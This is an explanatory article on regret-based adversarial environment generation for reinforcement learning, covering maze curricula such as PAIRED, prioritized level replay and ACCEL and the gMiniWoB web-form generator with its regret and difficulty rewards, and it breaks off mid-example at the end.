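# Adversarial environment generation beyond grid worlds: web navigation, driving and locomotion

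## Regret-driven environment generation and what it achieved in mazes

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent gets an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. Its return is the sum of its rewards over one attempt, with later rewards counting slightly less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return. Most training happens in simulators, because trial and error in the real world costs money and can do harm. But Jiang (2023) explains in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that agents easily overfit, mastering the simulations they trained on without learning anything that helps them elsewhere.

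In adversarial environment generation, a second process, the generator, proposes new environments throughout training and favours those in which the agent being trained (the learner) does worse than it could. Researchers developed the main algorithms between 2020 and 2022, mostly on small grid mazes, under the name unsupervised environment design. They also applied the idea, in some cases in the same papers, to websites, race tracks, traffic scenarios and terrain for walking robots.

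### Levels and free parameters

Such a task is usually modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, which fixes in advance the states, actions, observations, reward function and discount factor, along with the rules for how actions change the state and what the agent sees. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) added a set Θ of parameters that the developer leaves open, and called the result an underspecified decision process. Choosing a value θ from Θ produces one fully specified environment, called a level. The set of choices that define a level is the parameterization.

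The maze is a grid of 15 by 15 tiles with a wall around the edge, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 tiles to fill. The free parameters are the positions of the learner, the goal and a limited number of wall blocks. The learner sees only a small patch of tiles in front of it, and it can turn left, turn right or step forward. It earns a reward only for reaching the goal, and the reward is larger if it gets there sooner. In a later version of the task, the reward is 1 − T/250, where T is the number of steps taken and 250 is the maximum allowed. These rules determine which mazes are possible, but not which ones the learner should train on or in what order.

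### Random levels, hostile levels and regret

The simplest way to generate levels is domain randomization, which draws them at random and ignores how the learner is doing. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021), a Google Research blog post, shows an agent trained this way failing to find the goal in a map of four plain rooms. Random placement could have produced that map, but randomly scattered blocks rarely line up into walls, so the agent had hardly practised walking around them.

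In minimax training, the generator is a second reinforcement-learning agent whose reward is the negative of the learner's return. In a maze, the generator can guarantee the learner a return of zero by walling off the goal, and the generators in experiments by Dennis and colleagues did build mazes with unreachable goals. The learner then scores zero whatever it does, so it can't learn which actions are better.

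Regret repairs this by comparing the learner with the best that anyone could do on the same level:

$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*} V^{\theta}(\pi^*) - V^{\theta}(\pi)$$

Here V is the expected return of a policy on level θ, π is the learner's policy, and π* ranges over all possible policies. A level has zero regret if it is impossible, because the best policy also gets no return there, or if the learner already plays it perfectly.

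Suppose a learner that solves a maze in T steps earns a reward of 1 − T/250. The shortest route takes 25 steps in an easy maze and 75 in a hard one, and a third maze has no route to the goal. An untrained learner fails in all three. After some training, it can finish the easy maze in 30 steps.

| Maze | Best return | Untrained learner's return | Regret | Return after learning the easy maze | Regret |
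|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given an easy, a hard and an impossible maze, a generator that maximizes regret picks the easy one first, then the hard one, and never the impossible one. The learner initially scores zero on all three, so a hostile generator has no basis for choosing among them. Once the learner has solved the easy maze, the hard and impossible mazes still both score zero. After it solves the hard maze too, the hostile generator picks the impossible one from then on. Domain randomization spends a third of training on the impossible maze throughout. Jaques and Dennis point out that the order from easy to hard depends on the reward for speed. With a flat reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the easy and hard mazes would start with the same regret.

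Dennis and colleagues also proved that if some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then so does a policy that minimizes its worst-case regret. The proof requires returns to vary less among successes, and less among failures, than the gap between the lowest success and the highest failure. Their maze reward doesn't meet this condition, because successes earn from 0.1 to almost 1 and failures earn 0. The theorem therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee this result in mazes.

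### PAIRED: a second learner as the yardstick

Nobody knows the best policy for every level, so practical methods have to estimate regret. Dennis and colleagues did this by adding a second learner, the antagonist. Their algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains the antagonist network at the same time as the generator network and the protagonist network, which is the learner the developer wants to keep.

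1. The generator starts from an empty grid and places one object at a time, each time choosing one of the 169 tiles. It places the agent, then the goal, then 50 blocks. A block on an occupied tile has no effect, so the generator can also build sparser mazes.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the finished maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
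4. The generator and the antagonist update their policies to raise that number, and the protagonist updates its own to lower it.

If the maze is impossible, both players score zero and the generator earns nothing. It earns most from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. In a variant of step 4, the two players learn from the ordinary maze reward instead. Players trained this way learned to solve longer mazes, perhaps because the regret signal is noisy, since it depends partly on the other player's performance.

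At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own policy. If training reaches one where the generator and antagonist also could not do better against the protagonist by changing their policies together, then no other policy would give the protagonist a smaller maximum regret over all levels. Training is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium, and training several networks against one another does not always converge.

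Dennis and colleagues tested zero-shot transfer, meaning performance on unseen levels without further training. PAIRED's protagonists reached the goal in 40% of trials in a hand-drawn spiral labyrinth and 18% in a branching maze full of dead ends. Learners trained with a hostile generator succeeded in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained with domain randomization failed in both mazes. These percentages are rough because they come from five training runs with ten trials each, but the ordering is clear.

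In an appendix experiment, Dennis and colleagues tried a second way of parameterizing mazes, in which the generator moved through the grid tile by tile and chose whether to place the agent, the goal, a block or nothing on each one. This parameterization could represent the same mazes as the original, as well as denser ones. But the longest routes that the learners came to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the original parameterization. The researchers suspected that an untrained generator working tile by tile mostly produced impossible mazes, so both players scored zero and the generator never received a regret signal to learn from. They advised developers to check that random choices within a parameterization produce feasible levels.

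### Prioritized level replay: keeping the useful random levels

A learned generator adapts slowly because it changes only through its own training. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) does not use one. Its method, PLR, draws random levels, scores each after the learner has played it, and returns to those with high scores. PLR therefore curates levels without designing any. It needs only a simulator that can produce a level from an identifying number and reproduce it on request.

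The score comes from the learner's own predictions. Alongside its policy, the learner trains a value function V(s), which predicts the return still to come from state s. The error of that prediction at one time step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where r is the reward and γ the discount factor. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel scored a level by the average size of these errors, each combined with the discounted errors that follow it. On a level far beyond the learner's ability every attempt fails, the value function correctly predicts failure, and the errors are small. On a level it has mastered they are small again. They are large where the learner sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, which is where practice ought to help most.

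Replay then samples levels by score rank with weight 1 − ρ and by time since the learner last played them with weight ρ. The second term favours the levels left unplayed longest, because their scores were measured on an older policy. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses this sampling rule.

A year later, *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) connected the method to regret and introduced a robust variant. The original method trains the learner on both new random levels and replayed ones, while the robust variant trains it only on replayed ones. Before each episode, the algorithm randomly chooses between a new level and a stored one. If the level is new, the learner plays it without training on it, and the algorithm scores it and may store it for replay. The robust variant leaves random levels out of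 training because they push the policy towards doing well on average levels at the expense of the worst ones. At equilibrium, the policy's worst-case regret exceeds the best possible by at most 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p), where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns and p is the share of training that comes from replayed, high-regret levels, so the gap is zero when p = 1.

The proof assumes that the score really is regret, which the average size of prediction errors is not. Jiang and colleagues therefore used two other scores. Positive value loss counts only the errors in which things went better than the learner predicted:

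$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max(A_t, 0)$$

A_t combines the error at step t with all the later ones in the episode, T is the episode's length, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. Maximum Monte Carlo compares the predictions with the highest return R_max that the learner has ever achieved on that level:

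$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\right)$$

In both, the learner's own best moments stand in for the perfect policy, and the antagonist is no longer necessary.

Surprisingly, replaying randomly generated mazes worked better than training a generator to design them. After 250 million training steps, with at most 25 blocks per maze and ten runs per method, the average score over eight unfamiliar test mazes was 0.6 for robust replay, 0.5 for the original replay, 0.4 for domain randomization, 0.2 for PAIRED and 0.0 for the hostile generator. Robust replay used half as many policy updates as the original. Well before 250 million steps, both versions of replay had also passed the results PAIRED reached after 3 billion. When Jiang and colleagues kept the replay but replaced the random generator with PAIRED's, the score was 0.4, no better than domain randomization.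 The PAIRED variants also took longer, about 160 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 100 for replay and 40 for domain randomization.

Domain randomization beat PAIRED in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, reversing the previous year's result, partly because the block budgets had changed. In the 2020 comparison, PAIRED's generator could place up to 50 blocks and domain randomization only 25. Jiang and colleagues gave both 50, and random mazes with that many blocks already contain plenty of corridors and dead ends. The block budget had mattered more than whether the generator was random or trained. After about 500 million steps, domain randomization solved almost every test maze, as did all the methods with replay.

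Jiang and colleagues suggested that regret in such mazes may depend on only a few features of the layout, which would let random search find good levels quickly. They also warned that replay can only be as good as the levels it chooses from, and that random search might fail in larger, more complicated domains.

### ACCEL: replay plus editing

Replay cannot build on a good maze once it has found one. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder et al., 2022) added that ability with ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which keeps robust replay and makes small changes to stored levels.

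In the main maze experiment, ACCEL starts from empty rooms. Eight times out of ten, it takes a level from the store and the learner trains on it. ACCEL then makes five random edits to that level, such as adding a block, removing one or moving the goal. The learner plays the edited maze without training on it, and ACCEL scores both versions by positive value loss and keeps those that score high enough. The other two times, it draws and scores a new level, as robust replay does. Mazes therefore become complicated only through a chain of edits, each of which produced a high-scoring level.

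ACCEL's editing works if regret changes smoothly with the maze parameters, so that a maze a few blocks away from a useful one is probably useful too. Sometimes a single added block will close the only route, but the scoring step should keep such mazes out of the store. Small edits also prevent rote learning. Parker-Holder and colleagues show three descendants of one maze that look nearly the same from the starting tile but need different routes to the goal. Because the learner still trains only on curated levels, ACCEL keeps the minimax-regret property, again provided that training reaches equilibrium.

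Each method trained its learners for 20,000 policy updates, roughly 350 million steps, before a test on twelve unfamiliar mazes. ACCEL succeeded in 90% of attempts on average, or 88% when it began from random mazes instead of empty rooms. Robust replay succeeded in 71% and domain randomization in 62%. In mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, with no further training and episodes of more than 5,000 steps, ACCEL's learners succeeded 53% of the time and those from robust replay 25%, while every other method failed. The successful learners had roughly adopted the rule of keeping the left hand on the wall, which works in a connected maze of any size if followed without lapses. At 101 by 101 tiles, lapses left ACCEL with a success rate of 7 to 8%, and robust replay and domain randomization with 4%.

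Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested variants of the method in shorter runs of 10,000 updates, evaluated on eleven mazes. Learners trained with random edits solved 79% of attempts. Replacing the edits with extra random levels lowered this to 58%, below the 69% for ordinary replay, so the gain came from editing. When the editor was trained by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring levels, learners solved 74%. The difference from random edits is about one standard error, too small to show that training the editor did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. As in the comparison between PAIRED and replay, random proposals with a good filter did at least as well as proposals from a trained network.

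### What the scores pick out

All of this rests on scores that are supposed to approximate regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether they do. They used a simulated wheeled robot that finds its way with a laser range sensor, collected 2,500 levels spread evenly from never solved to always solved, and compared each score with the learner's success rate p. They also compared the scores with learnability:

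$$\text{learnability} = p(1-p)$$

The factor p is the chance that an attempt gives the learner a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much room it has to improve. The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when the learner succeeds half the time, and falls to zero on levels it always or never solves.

Maximum Monte Carlo showed no correlation with learnability and a slight one with plain success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but so noisily that levels the learner had already mastered kept reappearing in training. Rutherford and colleagues attributed this to the value function, which predicts returns poorly when the agent sees little of its surroundings. True regret worked well as a score in the settings where they could compute it, so their criticism applies to the estimates rather than the theory. Their own method plays thousands of random levels, keeps those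 with the highest p(1 − p) and trains on a mixture of these and new random ones. It beat domain randomization, replay and ACCEL in four domains, including grid mazes.

For the untrained learner in the three-maze example, p is zero in every maze, so learnability scores the hard maze the same as the impossible one. Only true regret separates them. The two estimates do not help much, because a learner that has never reached the goal has R_max = 0 and rarely does better than it predicted. In practice, all three scores find levels that the learner already solves occasionally, and they miss a level just out of reach until the learner solves it by luck.

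The maze results above date from 2020 to 2022, and newer methods have surpassed them. *TRACED* (2025), which changes how replay scores levels, reached a higher median solved rate after 10,000 updates than ACCEL did after 20,000. However, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing regret estimates still fail to identify challenging levels. They also find that as the environment grows, it becomes harder to determine which of a learned generator's choices produced the regret. Their method rewards the generator more often and uses a new regret estimate, and its lead over earlier methods is widest in the largest environments.

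## How a generator builds a website out of page elements

A maze generator fills tiles on a grid, and almost any filling is still a maze. A website has no such grid, so before a generator can design a site, someone has to decide what it may place on a page, how the pages connect and what counts as finishing the task. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) made these decisions in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* for sites that consist mostly of forms, such as login pages and flight bookings, and named the result gMiniWoB, for generative MiniWoB.

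*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original MiniWoB as part of a platform for agents that carry out web tasks by keyboard and mouse. It has 80 public tasks, each a page of 160 by 210 pixels with a goal stated in words. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) extended it as MiniWoB++, adding longer tasks, forms whose layout changes between attempts, and goals that refer to the thing to click by a synonym. The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source machine-learning projects, now maintains a collection of more than 100 such tasks. Programmers wrote them all by hand, so a generator can't use them to produce a site that nobody has thought of.

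### The learner's side of the task

A browser stores a page as a tree of elements, the Document Object Model or DOM. A form is a branch of the tree that holds labels, text boxes and buttons, and each element has attributes such as its type and its text. In gMiniWoB the learner observes this tree instead of a picture of the page. It also receives an instruction, which is a list of fields that each have a key and a value, such as "Departure Date: Friday" or "Destination Airport: Los Angeles (LAX)". On a given site, only the values change from one attempt to the next.

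The learner acts by pairing an element with a field, which types the field's value into the element. It never composes any text of its own. The Farama Foundation's *Web Navigation* page, which documents a maintained version of the environment, gives each pair a single number:

$$\text{action} = \text{field index} \times \text{number of elements} + \text{element index}$$

A page with 20 elements and an instruction with 4 fields therefore offers 80 actions at every step, compared with three for the maze learner. Adding one text box and a matching instruction field raises the number to 21 × 5 = 105.

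If the instruction has F fields, the learner earns 1/F each time it enters one correctly. At the end it gets +1 for completing the task or −1 for failing, and every step costs a small penalty. The partial rewards go back to earlier work on a flight-booking page by Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate the Web*. That page had about 100 elements and more than 14 million possible instructions, so a learner exploring at random almost never finished a booking and had nothing to learn from. Gur and colleagues defined a potential Φ, the share of the relevant elements that already match the goal, and paid the learner for changes in it:

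$$r_t = \gamma\left(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right)$$

Entering the right date on a form with three fields raises Φ by 1/3. Opening the calendar without choosing a date leaves Φ unchanged and earns no reward, and overwriting a correct entry with a wrong one loses the reward for that entry. Ignoring discounting and the step penalty, a learner that correctly fills three of five fields and then runs out of time ends with 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and one that completes the form ends with 2.

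### From templates to primitives

In their 2021 paper, Gur and colleagues ruled out the most general generator, one that assembles arbitrary HTML elements, because most of the resulting pages would make no sense. For example, the generator might put a "First Name" label above the username box. The instruction contains both a first name and a username, so the learner couldn't tell which to enter. Such a form could do more harm than a maze with no route to the goal, which only wastes an attempt, because a learner rewarded for typing the username under "First Name" would learn to ignore labels.

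gMiniWoB therefore gives the generator larger pieces. Its programmers wrote a small set of DOM templates, fragments of a page in which some elements and attributes are variables. The input template, for example, has a text box and an optional label under a common parent. Setting the label to "First Name" gives one usable piece, and dropping the label and writing "First Name" inside the box gives another. Either way the text and the box stay together. A template with all its variables settled is a primitive, and the generator chooses only among primitives.

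Gur and colleagues describe 40 primitives from 11 templates, of which 26 are active and 14 passive. An active primitive counts towards the reward, and placing one on a page automatically adds its field to the instruction. A passive primitive does not count. Most passive primitives are distractions, though the learner needs some of them, such as the buttons, to get from page to page. The list in their appendix divides up slightly differently, into 24 active and 16 passive primitives from 12 templates:

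| Template | Active primitives | Passive primitives |
|---|---|---|
| Text input | 18, such as username, password, city, card number and departure airport | 1 (search box) |
| Multiple choice | 4 (cabin, flight type, card type, number of people) | 0 |
| Checkbox | 2 ("remember me" and "stay logged in") | 0 |
| Button | 0 | 4 |
| Label | 0 | 3 |
| Link | 0 | 2 |
| Navigation bar, carousel, product deck, shopping cart, product media, footer | 0 | 1 each |

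Nearly half the primitives are the same text box under different names, and the main skill a learner can pick up from these sites is matching the name of a box to the key of a field. Even the captcha is an ordinary text input whose answer comes with the instruction. Every primitive, including the passive ones, has at least one part that changes the page when the learner uses it, so a learner can take any number of steps clicking "previous" and "next" on a carousel.

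### One rollout of the generator

Like PAIRED's maze generator, the website generator is a neural network that makes a sequence of random choices. At each step it chooses an object and the page to put it on, whereas the maze generator chooses only a tile.

1. The generator draws a vector of random numbers z from a standard normal distribution, and a small network encodes it. The noise helps to vary the designs.
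2. A second network converts the encoding into probabilities for the number of pages, and the generator samples a number k, up to a fixed maximum.
3. The encoding becomes the first input to an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next.
4. At each of N steps, one network reads the LSTM's output and assigns a probability to every primitive, while another assigns a probability to every page. The generator samples one of each.
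5. An encoding of that pair becomes the LSTM's next input, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. Models that work this way are called autoregressive.
6. After N steps, a separate program, the renderer, writes the HTML and links the pages, for instance by adding a submit button.

The list of primitives also includes a SKIP action, which adds nothing. SKIP lets the generator produce small sites even though it always takes N steps. With aᵢ for the primitive and bᵢ for the page at step i, the probability of a whole design is

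$$\pi(k \mid z)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi(a_i \mid a_{<i},\, b_{<i},\, k, z)\;\pi(b_i \mid a_{<i},\, b_{<i},\, k, z)$$

Separate networks choose the primitive and the page at each step, so the page at step i depends on the earlier primitives but not on aᵢ. The generator therefore cannot pick a password box first and then choose the page with the username. It also does not receive the finished pages as input while it builds the site.

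Suppose that N is 8 and the generator has drawn two pages. It might continue as follows:

| Step | Primitive | Page | Field added to the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Navigation bar | 1 | none |
| 2 | Username | 1 | username |
| 3 | Departure airport | 2 | departure airport |
| 4 | Password | 1 | password |
| 5 | SKIP | – | none |
| 6 | Destination airport | 2 | destination airport |
| 7 | Product media | 2 | none |
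| 8 | SKIP | – | none |

The generator can move back and forth between pages, and the elements on each page appear in the order it chose them. In one example, page 1 has a navigation bar, a username box and a password box, and page 2 has two airport boxes above a product picture with a link. The renderer adds a button to each page.

The instruction has four fields, so the learner earns 1/4 for each correct entry. It sees all four fields on page 1, including the two airports, which it must not enter until page 2. The shortest solution takes six actions, because each page requires two entries and a button click.

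Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that 40 primitives on up to 10 pages allow about 10¹⁴ distinct tasks. They give no derivation, but the figure is close to the number of ways to choose nine primitives in order, 40⁹ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁴. There are far more mazes, about 10⁴³ with 50 blocks on 169 tiles, but most of them differ only in scattered blocks, whereas swapping one primitive for another usually changes what the learner has to do.

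The same primitives also work without a trained generator. Uchendu, Jabbour and colleagues (2025), in *A2Perf*, a benchmark for agents in practical tasks, build sites by drawing uniformly from 44 options: 42 primitives, "new page" and "stop". With a 1 in 44 chance of stopping at each draw, the average site has 42 primitives spread over two pages. They then sort the sites into three levels of difficulty, using for each page

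$$\text{difficulty} = -\log\left(\frac{n_{\text{active}}}{n_{\text{active}}+n_{\text{passive}}}\right)$$

and adding up the pages. The fraction is the chance that an agent choosing primitives at random hits an active one. Each page of the site above has two active primitives and one passive, not counting the buttons, so the chance is 2/3 per page and 4/9 for the site, which puts it in the middle level. By this measure a page with ten text boxes and nothing else has a difficulty of zero. Gur and colleagues took nearly the opposite view in 2021, arguing that active primitives make a page harder than passive ones do, because they lengthen the instruction as well as the page. For a learner that has to match boxes to fields, theirs is the more convincing account.

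### The task as a Petri net

The 2022 paper by Gur and colleagues also models these sites formally as Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes in which some steps can happen in any order. A Petri net consists of places, which stand for conditions such as "the username box is empty", and transitions, which stand for steps that change conditions. Tokens mark the places whose conditions currently hold. A transition can fire when every place leading into it has a token, and firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow. In the coloured version that Gur and colleagues use, a token also carries a value, here a piece of data from the instruction.

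In this model, a primitive is a short chain. For a date box, the chain runs from an initial place (the box is empty) through a transition (the learner enters the date) to an end place (the box contains the date). Primitives on the same page form parallel chains. Each page ends with a special transition called a gate, which can fire only after every active primitive on the page has reached its end place. Passive primitives don't lead to a gate.

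In the two-page example, the first gate fires once the learner has entered the username and password. This opens page 2 and puts tokens at the start of the two airport boxes. The second gate fires once the learner has entered both airports, and it ends the task. The net also defines the learner's decision problem, in which the state is the position of all the tokens and an action fires a transition. The learner observes only the primitives on the current page and the data in its instruction.

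Every site in this model is solvable. Each active primitive comes with its own field, so the learner always has the value it needs. No primitive depends on another on the same page, so the learner can complete them in any order and satisfy the gate. Because the net has no loops and a limited number of pages, the learner can repeat this on each page until it reaches the end. A page with n active primitives has n! successful orders, so the example has 2! × 2! = 4, all equally long.

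The maze generators could produce impossible levels, but gMiniWoB's representation excludes them before the generator is trained. This removes one of the main reasons for rewarding a generator with regret, and it also causes problems for regret itself.

A solvable site may still take more steps than the environment allows. The maintained version ends an attempt after six steps by default, which is just enough for the example, but a site with ten text boxes would need a higher limit. Solvable sites can also be unrealistic. Two of the generated pages that Gur and colleagues show each ask for a city, a card security code and an address, in different orders.

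The guarantee limits the generator to a narrow class of tasks. A gate needs all the active primitives on its page, so the generator cannot build a site that lets the user log in with either a password or a code sent by email. Petri nets can represent such a choice, but the family that Gur and colleagues use leaves it out, and they name alternative routes as an open question. Because the net has no loops, the learner never has to go back and correct an earlier page. Open-ended tasks, such as browsing for a gift, do not fit either, because they have no final state for the net to reach. The learner only copies values from its instruction, so no site requires it to compare items on the page. The 2018 flight-booking task, for example, ended with picking the cheapest flight, and that step cannot be built from the 40 primitives.

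Gur and colleagues note that adding such tasks would take extra networks in the generator to decide where each piece goes, as well as new primitives, and that every new domain needs its own renderer. They did use nearly the same generator for small grid worlds in which an agent picks up keys and balls and opens doors and boxes. The generator chose which of five subtasks to include, and the renderer placed the objects at random. The researchers had already specified by hand which subtasks depend on which.

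## Rewarding the website generator: why regret stalls and what a difficulty budget adds

In the mazes, rewarding regret led the generator to avoid impossible levels and favour the easiest ones that the learner still failed. Sites built from gMiniWoB's primitives are always solvable, so the generator has no impossible levels to avoid. Gur and colleagues (2022) argue that the preference for easy levels can also disappear, and that PAIRED is therefore a poor way to train a website generator. They changed how the algorithm estimates regret and added a reward that depends directly on the size of the site.

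### Why longer forms score higher

The argument uses a chain of states. The learner starts at the left end and moves one state left or right at each step. It earns +1 if it reaches the right end, N states away, before time runs out, and −1 otherwise. A form with N fields is similar, because the learner cannot move on until every entry is correct.

Suppose an untrained learner steps right with probability p and has exactly N steps. It succeeds with probability pᴺ, so its expected return is 2pᴺ − 1. A perfect policy earns 1 however long the chain is. The regret is therefore

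$$\text{Regret} = 1 - (2p^N - 1) = 2(1 - p^N)$$

With p = 0.5, this gives:

| Length of chain (N) | Chance of success | Learner's expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.03 | −0.94 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0.001 | −0.998 | 1.998 |

Every extra state raises the regret, so a generator that maximizes regret makes the chain as long as it can. Since the best return is always 1, maximizing regret here is the same as minimizing the learner's return, which is what the hostile maze generator did. Gur and colleagues warn that such a generator could slow learning more than random sites would. Extra steps for undoing mistakes would raise the chance of success, but if the step limit grows only in proportion to the chain's length, an undecided learner's chance still shrinks exponentially as the chain grows.

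The derivation assumes that the reward doesn't depend on speed. The 2022 paper treats the web reward as binary, but in 2021 Gur and colleagues wrote that it favours efficiency, because each step carries a small penalty. The actual reward has features of both. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per step. A one-page site with two fields takes three actions, so its best return is 2 − 0.03 = 1.97. A site with ten fields takes eleven actions, so its best return is 1.89. The penalty favours the shorter site by 0.08. But a learner that enters one field correctly and then runs out of time earns 1/2 − 1 = −0.5 on the short site and 1/10 − 1 = −0.9 on the long one, before penalties. If both attempts run to the same step limit, this difference favours the longer site by 0.4. The step penalty would have to exceed 0.05 to reverse the ranking.

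### When neither agent can finish

PAIRED measures regret against an antagonist that is also still learning, and on a difficult site the two agents usually get nearly the same return. Gur and colleagues (2021) describe a shopping site whose home page has many elements but only one button that leads to the account page. An exploring agent almost always acts wrongly there, so its returns fall in a narrow range. If the antagonist scores −1.05 and the protagonist −1.06, the generator's reward is 0.01. That reward doesn't show the generator that a smaller site might have given one of the agents a chance to succeed.

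An untrained generator probably starts in this position. At each step it chooses among 40 primitives and SKIP. If its choices are roughly uniform at first, it skips only about one step in 41, so its sites are almost full. Dennis and colleagues' tile-by-tile maze generator seems to have stalled for a similar reason, since its first mazes were mostly impossible.

The chain argument and the shopping example lead to opposite conclusions. On a chain of ten states, regret is almost 2 against a perfect policy but almost zero against an equally unskilled antagonist. A generator paired with a strong antagonist would make sites too long, and one paired with a weak antagonist would have nothing to learn from. Neither produces a steady progression from short forms to long ones.

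A third problem arises when the antagonist stops improving, because PAIRED's guarantee does not hold if training stalls before reaching an equilibrium. Suppose the best possible return on a flight-booking page is 1.9, but the antagonist gets stuck at an average of 0.6. Once the protagonist also averages 0.6, the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is still 1.3. The generator then earns no reward for proposing that page, so training no longer pushes the protagonist to do better than the antagonist. If the protagonist overtakes the antagonist, the estimate becomes negative and the generator learns to avoid such pages.

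### Best of two agents minus their mean

For their 2021 paper, Gur and colleagues stopped fixing in advance which agent is the antagonist. In Flexible PAIRED, agents A and P each play the new site once, and whichever does better serves as the yardstick:

$$\text{Regret} = \max\{R^A, R^P\} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R^A + R^P\right)$$

If A earns 2 and P earns −0.4, the regret is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Swapping the two scores leaves it at 1.2, whereas PAIRED's estimate would change from 2.4 to −2.4. The regret equals half the absolute difference between the two returns, so it is never negative. Both agents train on the ordinary task reward. As long as their returns differ, the regret gives the generator a positive reward, and the weaker agent keeps getting practice on sites that the stronger one handles better.

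Flexible PAIRED is closely related to learnability, the score p(1 − p) that Rutherford and colleagues later used in place of regret estimates. Suppose that success earns +1 and failure −1, and that both agents succeed on a site with the same probability P, independently of each other. The formula gives 1 when exactly one agent succeeds, which happens with probability 2P(1 − P), and 0 otherwise. The generator's average reward is therefore 2P(1 − P), twice the learnability. On the chain, that is 0.5 for one state and 0.002 for ten, so this estimate does not favour long forms when the agents are equally skilled.

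Flexible PAIRED's regret estimate remains zero when both agents fail every time or get stuck at the same level of skill. The method therefore helps when the antagonist stalls, but not when an untrained generator makes only sites that are too long for either agent to complete.

### A budget for the size of the site

To give that generator a signal, Gur and colleagues added a second term and called the combined method Flexible b-PAIRED, where b stands for budget. The generator minimizes

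$$O_{\text{budget}} = R^{A} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i = \text{SKIP} \mid a_{<i},\, b_{<i})$$

in addition to maximizing regret. Here Rᴬ is the return of the better agent, and the sum adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the generator gave to SKIP at each of its N steps. The logarithms are negative. When Rᴬ is positive, the generator lowers the term by making SKIP less likely, which produces larger sites. When Rᴬ is negative, it lowers the term by making SKIP more likely.

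For a generator with eight steps and a SKIP probability of 0.25 at each, the sum is 8 × ln 0.25 = −11.1. At a probability of 0.5, which produces smaller sites, it is −5.5. If the better agent completed the site and earned 2, the term is −22.2 for the larger sites and −11.1 for the smaller ones, so the generator moves towards larger sites. If the better agent failed with −0.9, the values are 10.0 and 5.0, and the generator moves towards smaller sites. The generator can therefore learn to simplify its sites even when both agents fail equally and the regret is zero.

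Gur and colleagues describe the sum as an approximation to the expected number of primitives, but the expected number can't exceed eight in this example, while the sum's magnitude grows without limit as the probability of SKIP approaches zero.

### CoDE: a population and a difficulty reward

The method in the 2022 paper, CoDE (Compositional Design of Environments), extends both ideas. It allows a population 𝒫 of any number of agents, each of which plays the site M times. The regret estimate, PopRegret, is the best agent's average return minus the average over the whole population:

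$$J^{\text{PopRegret}} = \max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_m\!\left[R_m(\pi^p)\right] - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{P}|} \mathbb{E}_m\!\left[R_m(\pi^i)\right]$$

Four agents that average 1.8, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.8 have a mean of 0.3, so PopRegret is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. A larger population makes it less likely that every agent is stuck in the same place, and its best member should come closer to the perfect policy. However, Gur and colleagues limited the population to two in their experiments, to match PAIRED, so the published results don't show how larger populations perform. With two agents, PopRegret is Flexible PAIRED applied to averages over several attempts.

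The difficulty reward depends on N, the number of primitives on the site, and on two thresholds, β for success and δ for failure:

$$J^{\text{Difficulty}} = \left(\mathbb{1}[R(\pi^p) > \beta] - \mathbb{1}[R(\pi^p) < \delta]\right)\frac{N}{N_{\max}}$$

Here πᵖ is the best agent on this site, and each bracket after 𝟙 counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Adding a primitive is thus a gamble, which pays off if at least one agent can still finish the site. A weight α between 0 and 1 mixes the two rewards:

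$$J = (1-\alpha)\,J^{\text{PopRegret}} + \alpha\,J^{\text{Difficulty}}$$

With α = 0.8, thresholds of zero, two agents and room for eight primitives, the generator's reward might be:

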